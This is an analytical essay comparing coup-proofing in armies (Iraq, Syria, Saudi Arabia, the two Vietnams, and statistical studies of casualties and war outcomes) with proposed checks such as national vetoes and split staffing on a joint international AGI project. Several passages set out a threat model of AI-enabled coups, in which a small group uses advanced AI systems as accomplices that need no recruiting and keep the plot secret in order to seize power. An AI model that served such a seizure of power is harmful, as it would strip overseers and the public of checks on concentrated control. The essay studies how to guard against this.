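# Coup-proofing's military costs and what they imply for checks on a joint AGI project

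## What is coup-proofing, and why compare it with checks on a joint AGI project?

Coup-proofing is political scientists' term for the measures a ruler takes to keep the armed forces from attempting a coup or succeeding in one. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, usually soldiers or officials. The political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011), who maintain a dataset of coups since 1950, include plotters from any elite within the state apparatus, including civilians. They count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

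Most research on coup-proofing finds that armies organised to prevent coups tend to fight worse. Some proposals for developing advanced AI would have several governments build it together, with national vetoes and with staff from different countries monitoring one another. Those safeguards look much like a ruler's precautions against his generals. If they have a similar effect, the project might end up slow or weak, and a rival with fewer safeguards might develop advanced AI first.

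### Three tools for guarding against an army

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, tried to explain why some Middle Eastern regimes had stopped falling to coups. Between March 1949 and the end of 1980, plotters attempted fifty-five coups in Arab states, and half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, by Quinlivan's count. Hafez al-Asad took power there in 1970 and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979, and both were still in power twenty years later despite military defeats. Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, compared their regimes with Saudi Arabia's and argued that all three had structures that made it hard for a small group inside the state to use its position to capture the rest. The tools that matter most for a comparison with AI are counterbalancing, loyalty vetting and divided command.

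Counterbalancing means keeping rival armed forces, so that one can resist another. In the 1970s the Saudi government based its regular army in new military cities on the edges of the country, near the likely invasion routes. It also kept a separate force, the National Guard, which recruits from tribes with old ties to the royal family. It put the Guard's larger units in garrisons at Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il, so any army column marching on the capital would have had to get past the Guard. Such a force has to be large enough, loyal enough and close enough to fight whichever units turn up at the palace, even if it couldn't win a civil war.

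Loyalty vetting means choosing and promoting people for political reliability instead of ability. Saddam Hussein used Baath Party dossiers, which recorded every member's tribal ties, to put trusted associates in key positions and sideline those whose loyalty he doubted. He did this for years before he took sole power.

Divided command means splitting authority over one force among several people or chains of command, so that none can act alone. Iraq's rulers learned the danger of undivided command in June 1973, when Nazim Kzar, the party's security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup. His plot was badly organised and had little political support, but he ran the regime's only security service. Afterwards the regime added more security agencies and split the army's command too. According to the army's chief of staff in 1990, the split had gone so far by then that the Republican Guard invaded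 Kuwait without his knowledge. This is his word alone, from an interview six years after the invasion, and he had reason to distance himself from it. But his claim fits the rest of Quinlivan's account, in which a parallel force answers to the ruler without going through the defence ministry.

Forces that check one another can also deadlock. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat, who commanded four brigades around Damascus, seemed ready to take over. Asad brought other guard units into the capital, and the two sides confronted each other from late February to the end of March 1984, when the brothers met and Rifaat gave way. The guard units protected Asad from a coup, but much of Syria's best-equipped force spent over a month with its guns trained on other Syrian units.

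### The ruler's dilemma

No ruler can fully escape the problem that a force strong enough to beat foreign enemies is also strong enough to overthrow the ruler. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, a review of the research, describes this as a trade-off between protection by the military and protection from the military, and extends it to enemies at home. A leader who weakens the army's capacity to organise a coup also weakens its capacity to put down a rebellion. Buying the officers off with money and equipment doesn't fully avoid the trade-off, because a better-equipped army is also better equipped for a coup.

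Coup-proofing can reduce military effectiveness, meaning how well a force fights with the people and equipment it has. Quinlivan finds that guard forces get the newest weapons, better pay and more training, and that some of them fight well. The losses occur at higher levels of command, where someone has to bring the right units together at the right place and time.

The 1973 war with Israel is Quinlivan's closest thing to a controlled comparison. Shortly before it, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the front-line brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the fighting in Sinai. Syria gave them to the guards and to two divisions it held back, so the three infantry divisions that made the opening assault had surprise and a scripted plan but not the best tanks. Syria sent in the modern tanks later, in desperate attempts to break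 through, and the guards seem to have lost much of their T-62 force in a single attack by two battalions. Egypt and Syria had the same enemy and the same tank, but their terrain and war plans differed, and a commander with no fear of a coup might also hold back a strong reserve. The case is therefore convincing evidence of how coup-proofing could damage an army's performance, but not of how much damage it did.

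Scholars also disagree about how strict the dilemma is. Quinlivan thought that rulers who fear coups can still tolerate skilled officers, and may even want them, because a properly trained officer knows how much force it would take to defeat the palace guard and will want more units before trying. Each extra unit means more conspirators, more messages between them and a better chance that the secret police intercept one. By contrast, Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, which compares North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975, argues that coup-fearing regimes hold back military expertise because the skills that win conventional wars also make an army dangerous at home.

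Applied to AI, Quinlivan's view suggests that checks on a project might make coordination worse but leave its researchers as good as ever, while Talmadge's suggests that fear of a takeover tends to reduce competence itself.

Two of Quinlivan's three regimes have since fallen, neither to a coup. An American-led invasion removed Saddam Hussein in 2003. In Syria, rebels drove out Asad's son Bashar in December 2024, eleven days into their offensive and after thirteen years of civil war. Belhadj Klaz (2024), in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, blames the intelligence services for the army's disintegration. The two defeats are roughly what the dilemma would predict, but they aren't strong evidence for it, because the United States would have beaten almost any army Iraq could have raised.

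### What a joint AGI project would be

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do. A joint AGI project would be one that several governments fund and oversee together. It exists so far only as a family of proposals. Earlier writers mostly took the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model, while Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) prefers Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up to own a global satellite network, because people are likely to use AGI mainly for commerce. (Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI.)

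Supporters hope that pooling money, chips and researchers would give the members a longer lead over the next developer, and that they could use some of that time to proceed carefully. They also want to keep any one country from controlling the result. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes both points, though it lists bureaucracy and falling behind competitors among the drawbacks.

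Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) sets out the conditions behind the concern about control. Whoever governs the first project to build AGI decides what the AI must obey. If the AI then speeds up AI research enough, the project would soon have far more capable systems than anyone else, and might be able to disarm every other power. The project would then be in effect a world government, whatever its charter said. Nobody knows whether progress would be that fast or that concentrated, and Forethought claims only that the possibility is serious. Putting several governments in charge reduces the danger, because the others can resist if one turns authoritarian.

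But the same analysis implies that internal checks would matter more in a consortium, because there would be fewer checks from outside. If a single country were about to pull ahead, outsiders could threaten to attack it or cut off its chip supplies. A consortium would be harder to threaten because it would have more military power and might contain the whole chip supply chain.

Inside the project, the fear is of an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group uses control of advanced AI to seize power. Conventional plotters need many accomplices, and coup-proofing depends on that need. In Quinlivan's account, a ruler is safer when a coup requires more units and more conspirators, because somebody will talk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how developers govern the AI they use internally, points out that plotters with highly advanced AI might need very few accomplices,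 and that they could act more secretly and quickly because governments see little of what developers run in-house. AI systems that do the conspirators' work don't have to be recruited and may not reveal the plot.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites reports that the American military has already used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in the raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and for targeting in the fighting with Iran. These uses are very different from a coup, but they put frontier AI inside the institution where coups usually originate.

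For some people, this fear is a reason not to centralise at all. The essay *Should there be just one western AGI project* tentatively argues against centralising because of the risk of concentrated power, but stresses how uncertain this judgement is. Others would centralise and add safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that an American project have a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or block key decisions, such as training a new model. In a joint project, members could hold that blocking power themselves through a national veto, which lets a member state block a decision by refusing consent. They could also use split staffing, which distributes posts or tasks among nationals of different members so that no country's staff can run the project alone. Both would restore some of the need for accomplices that AI removes, because a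 would-be usurper would need help from people who answer to other governments.

### The warning as an argument

Anyone who knows the military research might object that these checks amount to coup-proofing and will have its usual consequences. The objection has four steps.

1. Coup-proofing lowers military effectiveness.
2. National vetoes and split staffing resemble coup-proofing.
3. So vetoes and split staffing would slow or weaken a joint AGI project.
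4. Members would then hedge with covert national programmes, hiding AI development from their partners in breach of the agreement, and rivals could overtake the project.

Only step 1 is about something researchers have observed. Judging it means asking how coup-proofing weakens an army, how large the loss is, how well researchers have measured it, whether coup-proofing prevents coups, and whether an army can avoid the loss. Step 2 depends on how closely the proposed checks resemble coup-proofing in who would hold which powers. Step 3 contains two predictions that need to be judged separately, that national vetoes would slow the project and that dividing staff and work among nations would weaken it. Step 4 also contains two predictions, that members would start covert programmes and that faster rivals would overtake a slower joint project.

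The inference from steps 1 and 2 to step 3 is by analogy, and it holds only if the checks share the feature of coup-proofing that causes the harm. If armies fight badly mainly because their units never train together, a laboratory where Dutch and Japanese engineers share an office every day might escape most of the damage, even with vetoes. If the harm comes instead from orders that need several approvals while events move quickly, vetoes look worse, especially if AI progress is fast.

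Step 4 doesn't depend entirely on step 3 either. A government might hide a national programme because it distrusts its partners, even if the joint project was going well, and a rival with more chips could overtake a project that had no checks at all.

No study appears to have tested the inference on an AI project, and there is no joint project to observe. The closest link between the two fields is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which advises governments to "coup-proof any plans for a single centralised AI project" and acknowledges that many of its security measures could reduce productivity. Evidence of how such measures affect performance in practice has to come from armies.

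## How does coup-proofing weaken an army?

Coup-proofing costs an army some money, but most of the damage comes from what its soldiers never learn and its officers dare not do.

### Why good soldiers make dangerous plotters

Talmadge gives the fullest account of how coup-proofing weakens an army. It covers four organisational practices: a regime's policies on promotion, training, command and information management. Each has one form that suits conventional war and another that suits a ruler afraid of a coup.

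| Practice | Form that helps win battles | Form that helps prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Officers rise on merit, and those who fail lose their commands | Loyal officers rise, and proven fighters may lose their commands |
| Training | Frequent, realistic exercises for both small and large units | Few exercises, little live fire, and only a few units at a time, especially near the capital |
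| Command | One clear chain, with wide discretion for officers in the field | Decisions reserved for the top, overlapping chains, frequent changes of post |
| Information | Units talk freely to one another and report bad news upwards | Little contact between units, informers among the officers, fear of reporting failure |

A coup is a small military operation. Several units have to reach the right places at the same time, under officers they are willing to follow, before anyone can organise a response. A counterattack needs much the same skills. Exercises teach these skills, but they also give a plotter an excuse to move tanks towards the capital. A general who wins battles gains admirers in other units. Officers who can act without asking headquarters could attack the palace before the ruler hears of it. When officers meet to compare reports from the front, they could just as easily be planning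 a coup.

Talmadge thinks rulers can rarely protect themselves by building a strong palace guard and letting the army train as it likes, because even a very good guard can't count on defeating a competent professional army. Rulers with large parallel forces therefore usually restrict the army as well. They accept a weaker army because a ruler who underestimates the risk of a coup seldom gets another chance, whereas most foreign wars leave some time to adapt.

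The theory also predicts that armies will suffer most under regimes with weak institutions and a history of conflict between government and officers. Such states tend to have other weaknesses too, so it would be a mistake to blame all their defeats on coup-proofing.

### Rival forces

Counterbalancing takes money, men and good units away from the front. *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge 2011) describes the growth of Iraq's Popular Army, a Baath Party militia that Saddam Hussein built up as a counterweight to the regular army. It had 100,000 members in 1979 and 250,000 a year later, when the regular army had 200,000. Its recruits usually got about two months of instruction, mostly in small arms, and many of their leaders were party members with no other qualification. The militia absorbed a great many men, though it was an odd choice of counterweight because it could hardly have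 stopped an armoured division.

The Republican Guard was a better force, but its main job was to protect the regime. In the autumn of 1980 one of its brigades helped take the Iranian town of Khorramshahr after other troops got stuck, and then went straight back to Baghdad.

Finally, coup-proofing weakens coordination. A modern attack depends on tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft arriving in the right order, and soldiers learn to do this by practising together. Rulers who want their forces to distrust one another tend to forbid joint training. In Sudduth's example, Muammar Gaddafi restricted it between the branches of Libya's armed forces, and they fought badly in Chad. But he also built a large parallel security apparatus, rotated officers often and promoted them for their ethnic and religious ties, so the Libyan case can't show how much harm each measure did.

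### Loyal commanders and able ones

Even a ruler who wants able commanders loses something by choosing only among people he trusts. Suppose that ability ranges evenly from 0 to 1, that the ruler can see it, and that it has nothing to do with loyalty. The chance that all *n* candidates score below some level *x* is *x* to the power *n*. Averaging over every possible level gives the expected score of the best candidate:

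1 − 1/(*n* + 1) = *n*/(*n* + 1)

With 100 candidates the best one scores 0.99 on average. With ten trusted candidates it is 0.91, and with three it is 0.75.

For a single post, a ruler can exclude nine candidates in ten and lose only about 8 per cent of the expected ability. The loss is much larger with many posts to fill. The top ten out of 100 candidates average about 0.95, but a ruler with ten posts and only ten trusted candidates has to appoint them all, and they average 0.5. The calculation also understates the loss where exceptional people are rare. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 100 stands about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten and 0.85 for the best of three. The same reasoning would apply to a laboratory that reserved posts by nationality.

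Talmadge argues that frightened rulers often select against ability instead of picking the best person available. In South Vietnam, the head of the American advisory mission complained in 1957 that the army was transferring efficient officers away from their duties. A South Vietnamese general later said that Nguyen Van Thieu, the president from the mid-1960s, kept good men out of senior commands because he expected them to overthrow him. In the simple calculation, a ruler who picks the weakest of ten candidates gets an average score of 0.09. Sudduth points out that officers also have little reason to learn to lead if promotion depends on loyalty.

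*Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), a formal model by the economists Egorov and Sonin, offers a reason why a ruler might prefer a less competent minister. The minister in the model has to judge how dangerous the ruler's enemies are, and he can also defect to them. A competent minister judges the danger more accurately, which makes him more useful to the ruler but also better able to tell when betraying the ruler would benefit him.

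For example, suppose one plot in four is strong and would have a 90 per cent chance of success if the minister joined it. The others are weak and would have a 10 per cent chance, so the average is 30 per cent. Suppose also that the minister would gain as much from a successful betrayal as he would lose from a failed one, so he should join only if the plot is more likely to succeed than fail. A minister who can't tell the plots apart puts the chance at 30 per cent every time and stays loyal, while one who can tell them apart joins only the strong plots, when the ruler most needs his loyalty.

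Threatening a harsher punishment does little to deter someone who expects the ruler to lose. To deter betrayal in this example, the penalty for failure would have to be nine times as bad as the prize is good. An insecure ruler has reason to pick the weaker minister, while a secure ruler, who faces a strong plot perhaps one time in a hundred, can accept the risk and hire the better one.

In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin himself called this a toy model, which gives a rough idea but is often no use for precise estimates. The model also concerns a political adviser's judgement rather than a general's skill in battle, so it fits the top of an army better than the middle ranks. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which subordinates choose how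 much loyalty to give, and able ones give less because they have better prospects if the ruler falls.

Quinlivan is more optimistic about skilled officers. He shares the premise of Egorov and Sonin's model, but he has in mind a well-guarded palace, where good judgement deters officers from attempting a coup. The two views differ mainly on how often a plot has a real chance of success. In a later model, Egorov and Sonin suggest that a ruler can get trapped: repression reduces the threat but gives him more to lose, so he puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence.

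### Slow orders and missing information

Rulers who fear coups tend to both centralise and divide command. Ngo Dinh Diem, who ruled South Vietnam until his generals overthrew him in 1963, set up a personal line of command from the presidential palace to the corps and divisions, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. He and later Thieu also kept separate chains of command for the paratroops, marines and rangers, so that if one of these forces rebelled, the president could call on the others. This structure would have made it very hard for any one commander to take over the whole army, but it also made it hard for these forces to communicate or act together, and commanders often got orders from several authorities at once.

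Coup-proofing slows an army down, because an officer who needs the ruler's consent to attack may get it after the opportunity has gone. Less obviously, it makes officers stop looking for opportunities, and this habit can outlast the ruler who caused it. Talmadge notes that South Vietnamese officers remained passive long after Diem's death.

Restricting information makes central control work even worse, because leaders are acting on bad reports. Diem's brother ran a secret political party with so many informers on the staffs of senior commanders that some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staff officers. One of Saddam's generals said that Iraqi commanders hid their losses because they feared execution, and so didn't get the reinforcements they needed. Talmadge reports that senior Iraqi officers later said they often got news of the front sooner from the media than from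 their own commanders there.

### Iraq before and after 1986

Iraq's war with Iran, from 1980 to 1988, is especially useful evidence because Saddam changed his policies partway through while fighting the same enemy.

According to one of his generals, Saddam Hussein compared the army to a pet tiger. At the start he used nearly every restriction in the table above. He promoted lieutenant colonels to major general and gave them divisions, though they had never held the commands in between. He sent few officers to the Soviet Union to train on their new Soviet weapons, because he feared they would return as communists. He moved commanders around often, and he and a small circle in Baghdad made almost all the battlefield decisions.

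In September 1980 Iraq attacked in the south with five divisions, against two under-strength Iranian divisions and two brigades. In some places the Iraqis outnumbered the Iranians by as much as six to one. Yet Khorramshahr, a town of 70,000 people, held out for about four weeks. The Iraqi troops had no training in street fighting, so their commanders had to rush a special forces brigade and the Republican Guard brigade through an improvised course in the middle of the battle. Iraq suffered 8,000 casualties and lost 100 tanks and other armoured vehicles in taking the town. It took no other major city in the south, and in December Saddam announced that he would pursue only defensive goals.

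The case that Iraq's army fought poorly is that it advanced slowly, let retreating Iranians get away, and failed to block the mountain passes through which Iran brought up reinforcements. Its casualties don't support that case, because any attacker loses many soldiers when fighting in towns, and Talmadge lists fewer losses for Iraq (10,000) than for Iran (15,000) in the autumn campaign as a whole.

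Iran's performance suggests that training mattered. Its regular army still had tank crews whom American instructors had trained under the Shah, and they manoeuvred and hit their targets better than the Iraqis did. Near Dezful, an under-strength Iranian tank battalion, with help from the Revolutionary Guard, stopped the advance of an Iraqi armoured division. The Revolutionary Guard's units had far less skill, although they held together under fire better than Talmadge's theory predicts. Religious zeal made them willing to charge in human waves, but it didn't enable them to carry out a complicated attack.

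Saddam began promoting some officers on their fighting record in 1982. He made larger changes, mainly to the Republican Guard, after Iran captured the Faw peninsula, Iraq's gateway to the Gulf, in February 1986. The Guard grew from two brigades early in the war to more than two dozen. Saddam moved the best officers from the rest of the army into the Guard and removed incompetent friends and relatives. Guard units left the front to retrain, from squad to corps, and rehearsed attacks on full-size copies of Iranian positions. Saddam also interfered less in operations, withdrew many of the political officers, stopped rotating commanders and let the services talk to one another.

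In April 1988 Iraq retook Faw in a short battle. It launched four more offensives by July and won back nearly all the territory it had lost in the previous five years. Iran accepted a ceasefire in August.

The timing fits the theory well, but other things had changed too. Iraq's army had grown to about 800,000 by 1987. Iraq was using chemical weapons and receiving some tactical intelligence from the United States, and Iran had lost very large numbers of men in frontal assaults. The Guard's exercises and attacks followed detailed scripts, so its officers may not have learned to improvise as much as the victories suggest. And since the Guard took the best officers from other units, part of its improvement must have come from weakening the rest of the army. But it's hard to explain the whole change without the new policies. Iraq had had heavier weapons than Iran since the war began, and had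 used chemical weapons since 1983, without making progress.

Saddam never relaxed all of his coup-proofing. The Guard, the regular army and the Popular Army kept separate chains of command. While he was improving the Guard for use against Iran, he formed a new Special Republican Guard, drawn mostly from the Guard's original members, to protect him in Baghdad. After the war he removed many of the commanders who had won it. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, partly attributes Iraq's return to poor performance in 1991 and 2003 to Saddam's changing view of the threats he faced, although in those wars Iraq faced the United States, a far stronger opponent than Iran.

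### Two Vietnamese armies

North and South Vietnam were more alike than most opponents in war. Both were poor, largely rural, authoritarian states that had emerged from French rule, and both governments interfered constantly in the army. But the South had a long record of coup plots, and its president, Thieu, had taken part in plotting himself. The North had never had a coup attempt, and many of its senior leaders held posts in both the party and the army.

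The difference is easy to see in training. The United States made it a priority for South Vietnam and provided the resources, but in the first half of 1969 about 66 per cent of the South's manoeuvre battalions did no training, and only 4 per cent did a month or more. Units at war have other reasons to skip exercises, but many commanders had also found excuses to avoid a six-week refresher course that the Americans proposed in 1966.

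The South's 1st Division was an exception. It was stationed near the border with the North, where the danger of invasion was greatest and where its troops were too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. Thieu gave it to Ngo Quang Truong, an able officer with no interest in politics, who chose his battalion commanders for their record and held regular, realistic exercises. Talmadge finds that it fought about as well as North Vietnamese units in the major battles. The division shared the South's culture, weaker nationalism and dependence on American help, so it is hard to blame the South's failures entirely on these factors.

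The division is an imperfect test of the theory because it served in the deadliest part of the country, and its soldiers may have learned as much from constant fighting as from Truong's exercises. It also did no better than other units in the final collapse of 1975, which Talmadge considers probably the strongest evidence against the theory. The 18th Division is also hard to explain. Its earlier record was unremarkable, but in April 1975 it defended the town of Xuan Loc, killing more than 2,000 North Vietnamese in four days while its own casualties were in the low hundreds. Thieu had let its commander run the battle without interference, which is consistent with the theory, but nobody knows whether the commander got his post through merit or luck.

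The North's army shows that political supervision doesn't have to ruin a force. Even its small units had some kind of political officer, and expulsion from the party ended a soldier's career. But military training usually took priority over political lessons, units met to criticise their own performance, and officers argued openly about strategy. Political officers and commanders competed for authority in the early 1960s. As the war escalated, commanders gained more authority than political officers, who looked after morale and indoctrination and were careful not to interfere with combat decisions.

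If laboratories work the same way, which is only an inference, supervisors who watch the work should hinder a project less than supervisors who must approve each step. But the North's leaders had little fear of a coup, so we can't tell from their army whether supervisors with so little power over operations would have stopped one.

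## How large is the loss, and how well is it measured?

The Iraqi and Vietnamese cases show how coup-proofing can damage an army, but a few wars can't show how large the loss typically is. Political scientists who compare many armies mostly find that coup-proofed armies do worse. One estimate suggests that an attacking army from a country with recent coups suffers about 50% more casualties per enemy casualty than an otherwise similar army, with a margin of error from almost no difference to twice as many. That estimate is based on coups, not coup-proofing, and there are good reasons to doubt that coup-proofing causes the whole gap.

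### Counting rival armies

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, expected coup-proofing to harm soldiers' leadership and initiative and the coordination between units. They also expected the harm to depend on the difference between the two sides, so that an army full of rivalries would do badly against a professional opponent but not necessarily against one with the same problems.

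They measure coup-proofing by the "effective number" of ground forces in a country. They list every organisation that could fight a ground battle, including paramilitary ones, and work out each one's share of the total personnel. Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, give the formula, which political scientists first used for counting political parties:

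effective number = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

Each *s* is one organisation's share. A country with one army scores 1, and one with two forces of equal size scores 2. If the army has 80 per cent of the personnel and a national guard has 20 per cent, the score is 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5.

Squaring the shares gives small forces very little weight, which is a problem for a study of coups. A palace guard of 6,000 beside an army of 194,000 raises the score only from 1 to 1.06, even if the guard has the country's best tanks and is stationed between the army and the palace. But Iraq in 1980 scores almost 2 if one counts its poorly trained Popular Army as a combat force.

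Pilster and Böhmelt use casualties to measure military performance. The usual measure is the loss-exchange ratio, which is enemy casualties divided by one's own, so an army that inflicts 2,000 casualties and suffers 1,000 has a ratio of 2. In Sudduth's summary, they found that the more an attacker coup-proofed relative to the defender, the lower its ratio was, as they had predicted. More attackers died for each defender killed.

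The score covers only counterbalancing, the use of rival forces. Böhmelt and colleagues regard this as the core of coup-proofing and use "counterbalancing" and "coup-proofing" interchangeably, but a ruler who vets every officer for loyalty and keeps a single army would still score 1. They accept that some divisions among security forces have nothing to do with coups. These divisions can also raise the score, for example when a state with a long border sets up a separate border force.

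These flaws bias the estimate in opposite directions. Counting border forces and the like adds noise, which tends to make the effect of real counterbalancing look smaller than it is. But rulers who build rival forces often also vet for loyalty and forbid joint training, as Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi did. The score's estimated effect then includes the harm from those practices, so a reader might blame rival forces for damage caused by bad promotions.

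### Two armies and one coefficient

In *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, Biddle and Long asked whether democracies fight better than other states. To answer this, they also had to estimate the effect of troubled relations between governments and armies, and this estimate is easy to express in casualties.

They analysed 223 battles from wars between 1900 and 1982. For each war, they checked whether one side had experienced more coups than the other in the five years before the war. They then compared the two sides' casualties, allowing for differences in troop numbers, democracy, schooling and main religion, and for how many tanks, aircraft and guns took part.

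The reported coefficient for an attacker with more coups than the defender is 0.399, with a standard error of 0.173. The outcome variable is the logarithm of the ratio of the attacker's casualties to the defender's, so a positive coefficient means relatively more casualties for the attacker. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the coefficient corresponds to multiplying that ratio by *e* to the power 0.399, or about 1.49.

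Suppose two armies with the same numbers, equipment and schooling attack similar enemies, and each inflicts 1,000 casualties. The first comes from a country that has had no more coups than its enemy, and it suffers 1,000 casualties. The second comes from a country that has had more coups than its enemy, and on this estimate it suffers about 1,490, which gives it a loss-exchange ratio of 0.67 instead of 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1,060 to about 2,090 casualties, so the handicap might be slight, or it might more than double the army's losses.

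The handicap looks smaller in defence. If a defender has had more coups than its attacker, the same calculation gives about 1,160 casualties instead of 1,000, and the interval includes the possibility of no handicap. A larger handicap in attack would fit Talmadge's account, because attacks usually need more coordination and initiative, but these estimates are too imprecise to establish that attack and defence differ.

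Biddle and Long's result for attackers holds up fairly well in their own checks. When they leave religion out of the model, the factor rises from 1.49 to 1.7, and they report that judging armies by ground gained or speed of advance makes no material difference. The result for defenders is less robust, because it is statistically significant only when they leave religion out.

They use religion as a rough stand-in for culture, which makes the result for defenders hard to interpret. Their category for Jewish attackers and Muslim defenders consists of Israel's attacks on Egypt, Syria, Jordan, Iraq and a Palestinian force. Syria and Iraq are also textbook cases of coup-proofing. If coup-proofing made them fight badly, a model that includes religion will count some of the damage as an effect of culture, and the 1,160 figure is too low. If those armies fought badly for some other reason, a model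 without religion will wrongly count the damage as an effect of their coups.

The larger problem is that a history of coups is a poor measure of coup-proofing. A coup can split an officer corps and lead to purges, so recent coups might weaken an army even if nobody had coup-proofed it. And a ruler whose precautions work will have no recent coups. Hafez al-Asad had held power for more than eleven years when Syria fought Israel in 1982, so on this measure his heavily guarded regime would presumably look as secure as Israel's elected government.

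For the same reason, the fall in the loss-exchange ratio from 1 to 0.67 can't be used to predict that checks would make a joint AGI project a third less productive. The fall reflects a history of coups rather than safeguards, and a laboratory has no obvious equivalent of a loss-exchange ratio.

### From battles to wars

Biddle and Long used casualties rather than victories as their measure because it is often hard to say who won. In the 1973 war, for example, Egypt crossed the Suez Canal, and by the end of the fighting Israeli forces had encircled an Egyptian army, yet Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, gained prestige in the Arab world.

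But casualties can mislead too. Iraq's loss-exchange ratio in the autumn of 1980 was a respectable 1.5, although its invasion of Iran had stalled.

Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, therefore looked at who won whole wars. They built the Wartime Civil-Military Relations Data Set, which covers coups and less obvious signs of trouble between rulers and armies. Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study, *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs*, describes thirteen questions that Narang and Talmadge answered for states at war over the past century. These included whether a separate intelligence service watched the army, whether the army had put down dissent in the previous five years, and whether political leaders and officers had a regular forum for exchanging information. The questions are much closer to the practices in Talmadge's case studies than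 a count of forces is.

Narang and Talmadge find that states are substantially less likely to win wars if they coup-proof or give their armies a large role at home, even after controlling for regime type and material strength. According to Chicago Policy Review, militaries that excluded officers for reasons other than merit, such as ethnicity or ideology, were about three times as likely to lose as militaries that didn't. Militaries with a large role in domestic administration lost at nearly three times the rate of others.

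Every military in the data that excluded officers lost, and did so in under six months. If there were few of them, this could be chance, since perfect records are most common in small groups. If there were only five, for example, and each had an even chance of losing anyway, all five would lose one time in 32. Across thirteen questions, one coincidence like that wouldn't be very surprising.

Hindsight could also affect the answers. Historians look harder for bad promotion systems in armies that lost, and they are more likely to get access to a defeated regime's files. Two armies might have been equally bad at promoting officers, but only the loser's practices were recorded.

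Narang and Talmadge found no significant effect from ideological training, which fits the good performance of North Vietnam's heavily indoctrinated army. They also found no significant effect from paramilitary organisations or heavily armed police. This second result is harder to reconcile with Pilster and Böhmelt, whose score depends on such rival forces.

The two studies may be measuring different things, since a rich state can suffer needless casualties because its forces don't cooperate and still win the war. A yes-or-no measure of whether a country has paramilitaries also treats a few thousand policemen the same as a parallel army. Or perhaps the number of rival forces mostly reflects how frightened a ruler is, and the damage comes from other things frightened rulers do, such as sidelining good officers.

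If sidelining good officers causes most of the damage, then by analogy a joint AGI project would probably lose more from barring the best candidates from posts because of their nationality than from having several teams. But a disagreement between two studies is weak evidence for this, and a statistically insignificant result doesn't prove that rival forces are harmless.

### Near the capital and far from it

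These comparisons give each country a single score, though a coup-proofed army can perform well in one place and badly in another. Rulers like to keep their best and most loyal units close. Powell (2017), writing about civil wars, argues that relying on coup-proofing causes the most trouble when a leader is reluctant to send those units away from the capital.

*Capital gains* (2026) applies a similar idea to battlefield performance. It assumes that government troops fight less effectively farther from the capital, and argues that the strength of this effect depends on how much the regime counterbalances.

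In theory, the dependence on distance could run in either direction. If the guards stay at home with the modern tanks, distant fronts get the worst troops, and distance should matter more. If a ruler instead lets distant units train and have good officers, as Nguyen Van Thieu did with South Vietnam's 1st Division, distance should matter less. An average over a whole army would hide both patterns and depend heavily on where the fighting took place.

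### Did coup-proofing cause the defeats?

A ruler who fears his officers often has other problems, such as little money, few educated recruits or a population that doesn't want to fight for him. These problems could produce the whole statistical pattern by themselves. Suppose half of all states are weak and lose 70 per cent of their wars, while the other half are strong and lose 30 per cent. Suppose 80 per cent of the weak states coup-proof, compared with 20 per cent of the strong ones, and that coup-proofing does no harm at all. The coup-proofed states would still lose 62 per cent of their wars, and the others 38 per cent.

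Researchers can adjust for the weaknesses they can measure. Biddle and Long adjust for troop numbers and schooling, and Narang and Talmadge adjust for material strength. But Biddle and Long's data contain almost nothing on the quality of weapons, and nobody has a good measure of whether soldiers think their government is worth dying for.

Biddle and Long's work on democracy shows how much an omitted factor can matter. Democracies appear to fight better than other states when they account only for democracy, troop numbers and weapons, but when they add coups, schooling and religion, democracy is associated with worse performance. The estimate for coups could also change if someone added a factor they left out.

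There is some evidence that threatened rulers coup-proof more. Kyzym, in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, compared changes in dictatorships that had survived a failed coup with changes in those that had not faced one, and found that counterbalancing increased moderately after failed coups. So an army may get a rival force because its officers are already plotting, and such an army might fight badly even without the rival.

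Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) shows how hard it is to separate the effects of coup-proofing from those of the political weakness that prompts it. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell 2014) describes how Zaire's ruler, Mobutu Sese Seko, began by building up a professional army and sending hundreds of officers to leading Western military schools. When the high command resisted his choice of prime minister, Mobutu withdrew the appointment. After that he relied on special units and competing security services. Shortly before rebels invaded Shaba province in 1977, the air force accidentally bombed Zaire's own ground troops. Powell attributes this to poor communication between the services. That is plausible, but a state whose generals could overrule the president on his choice of prime minister would probably not have had a first-rate army even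 without coup-proofing.

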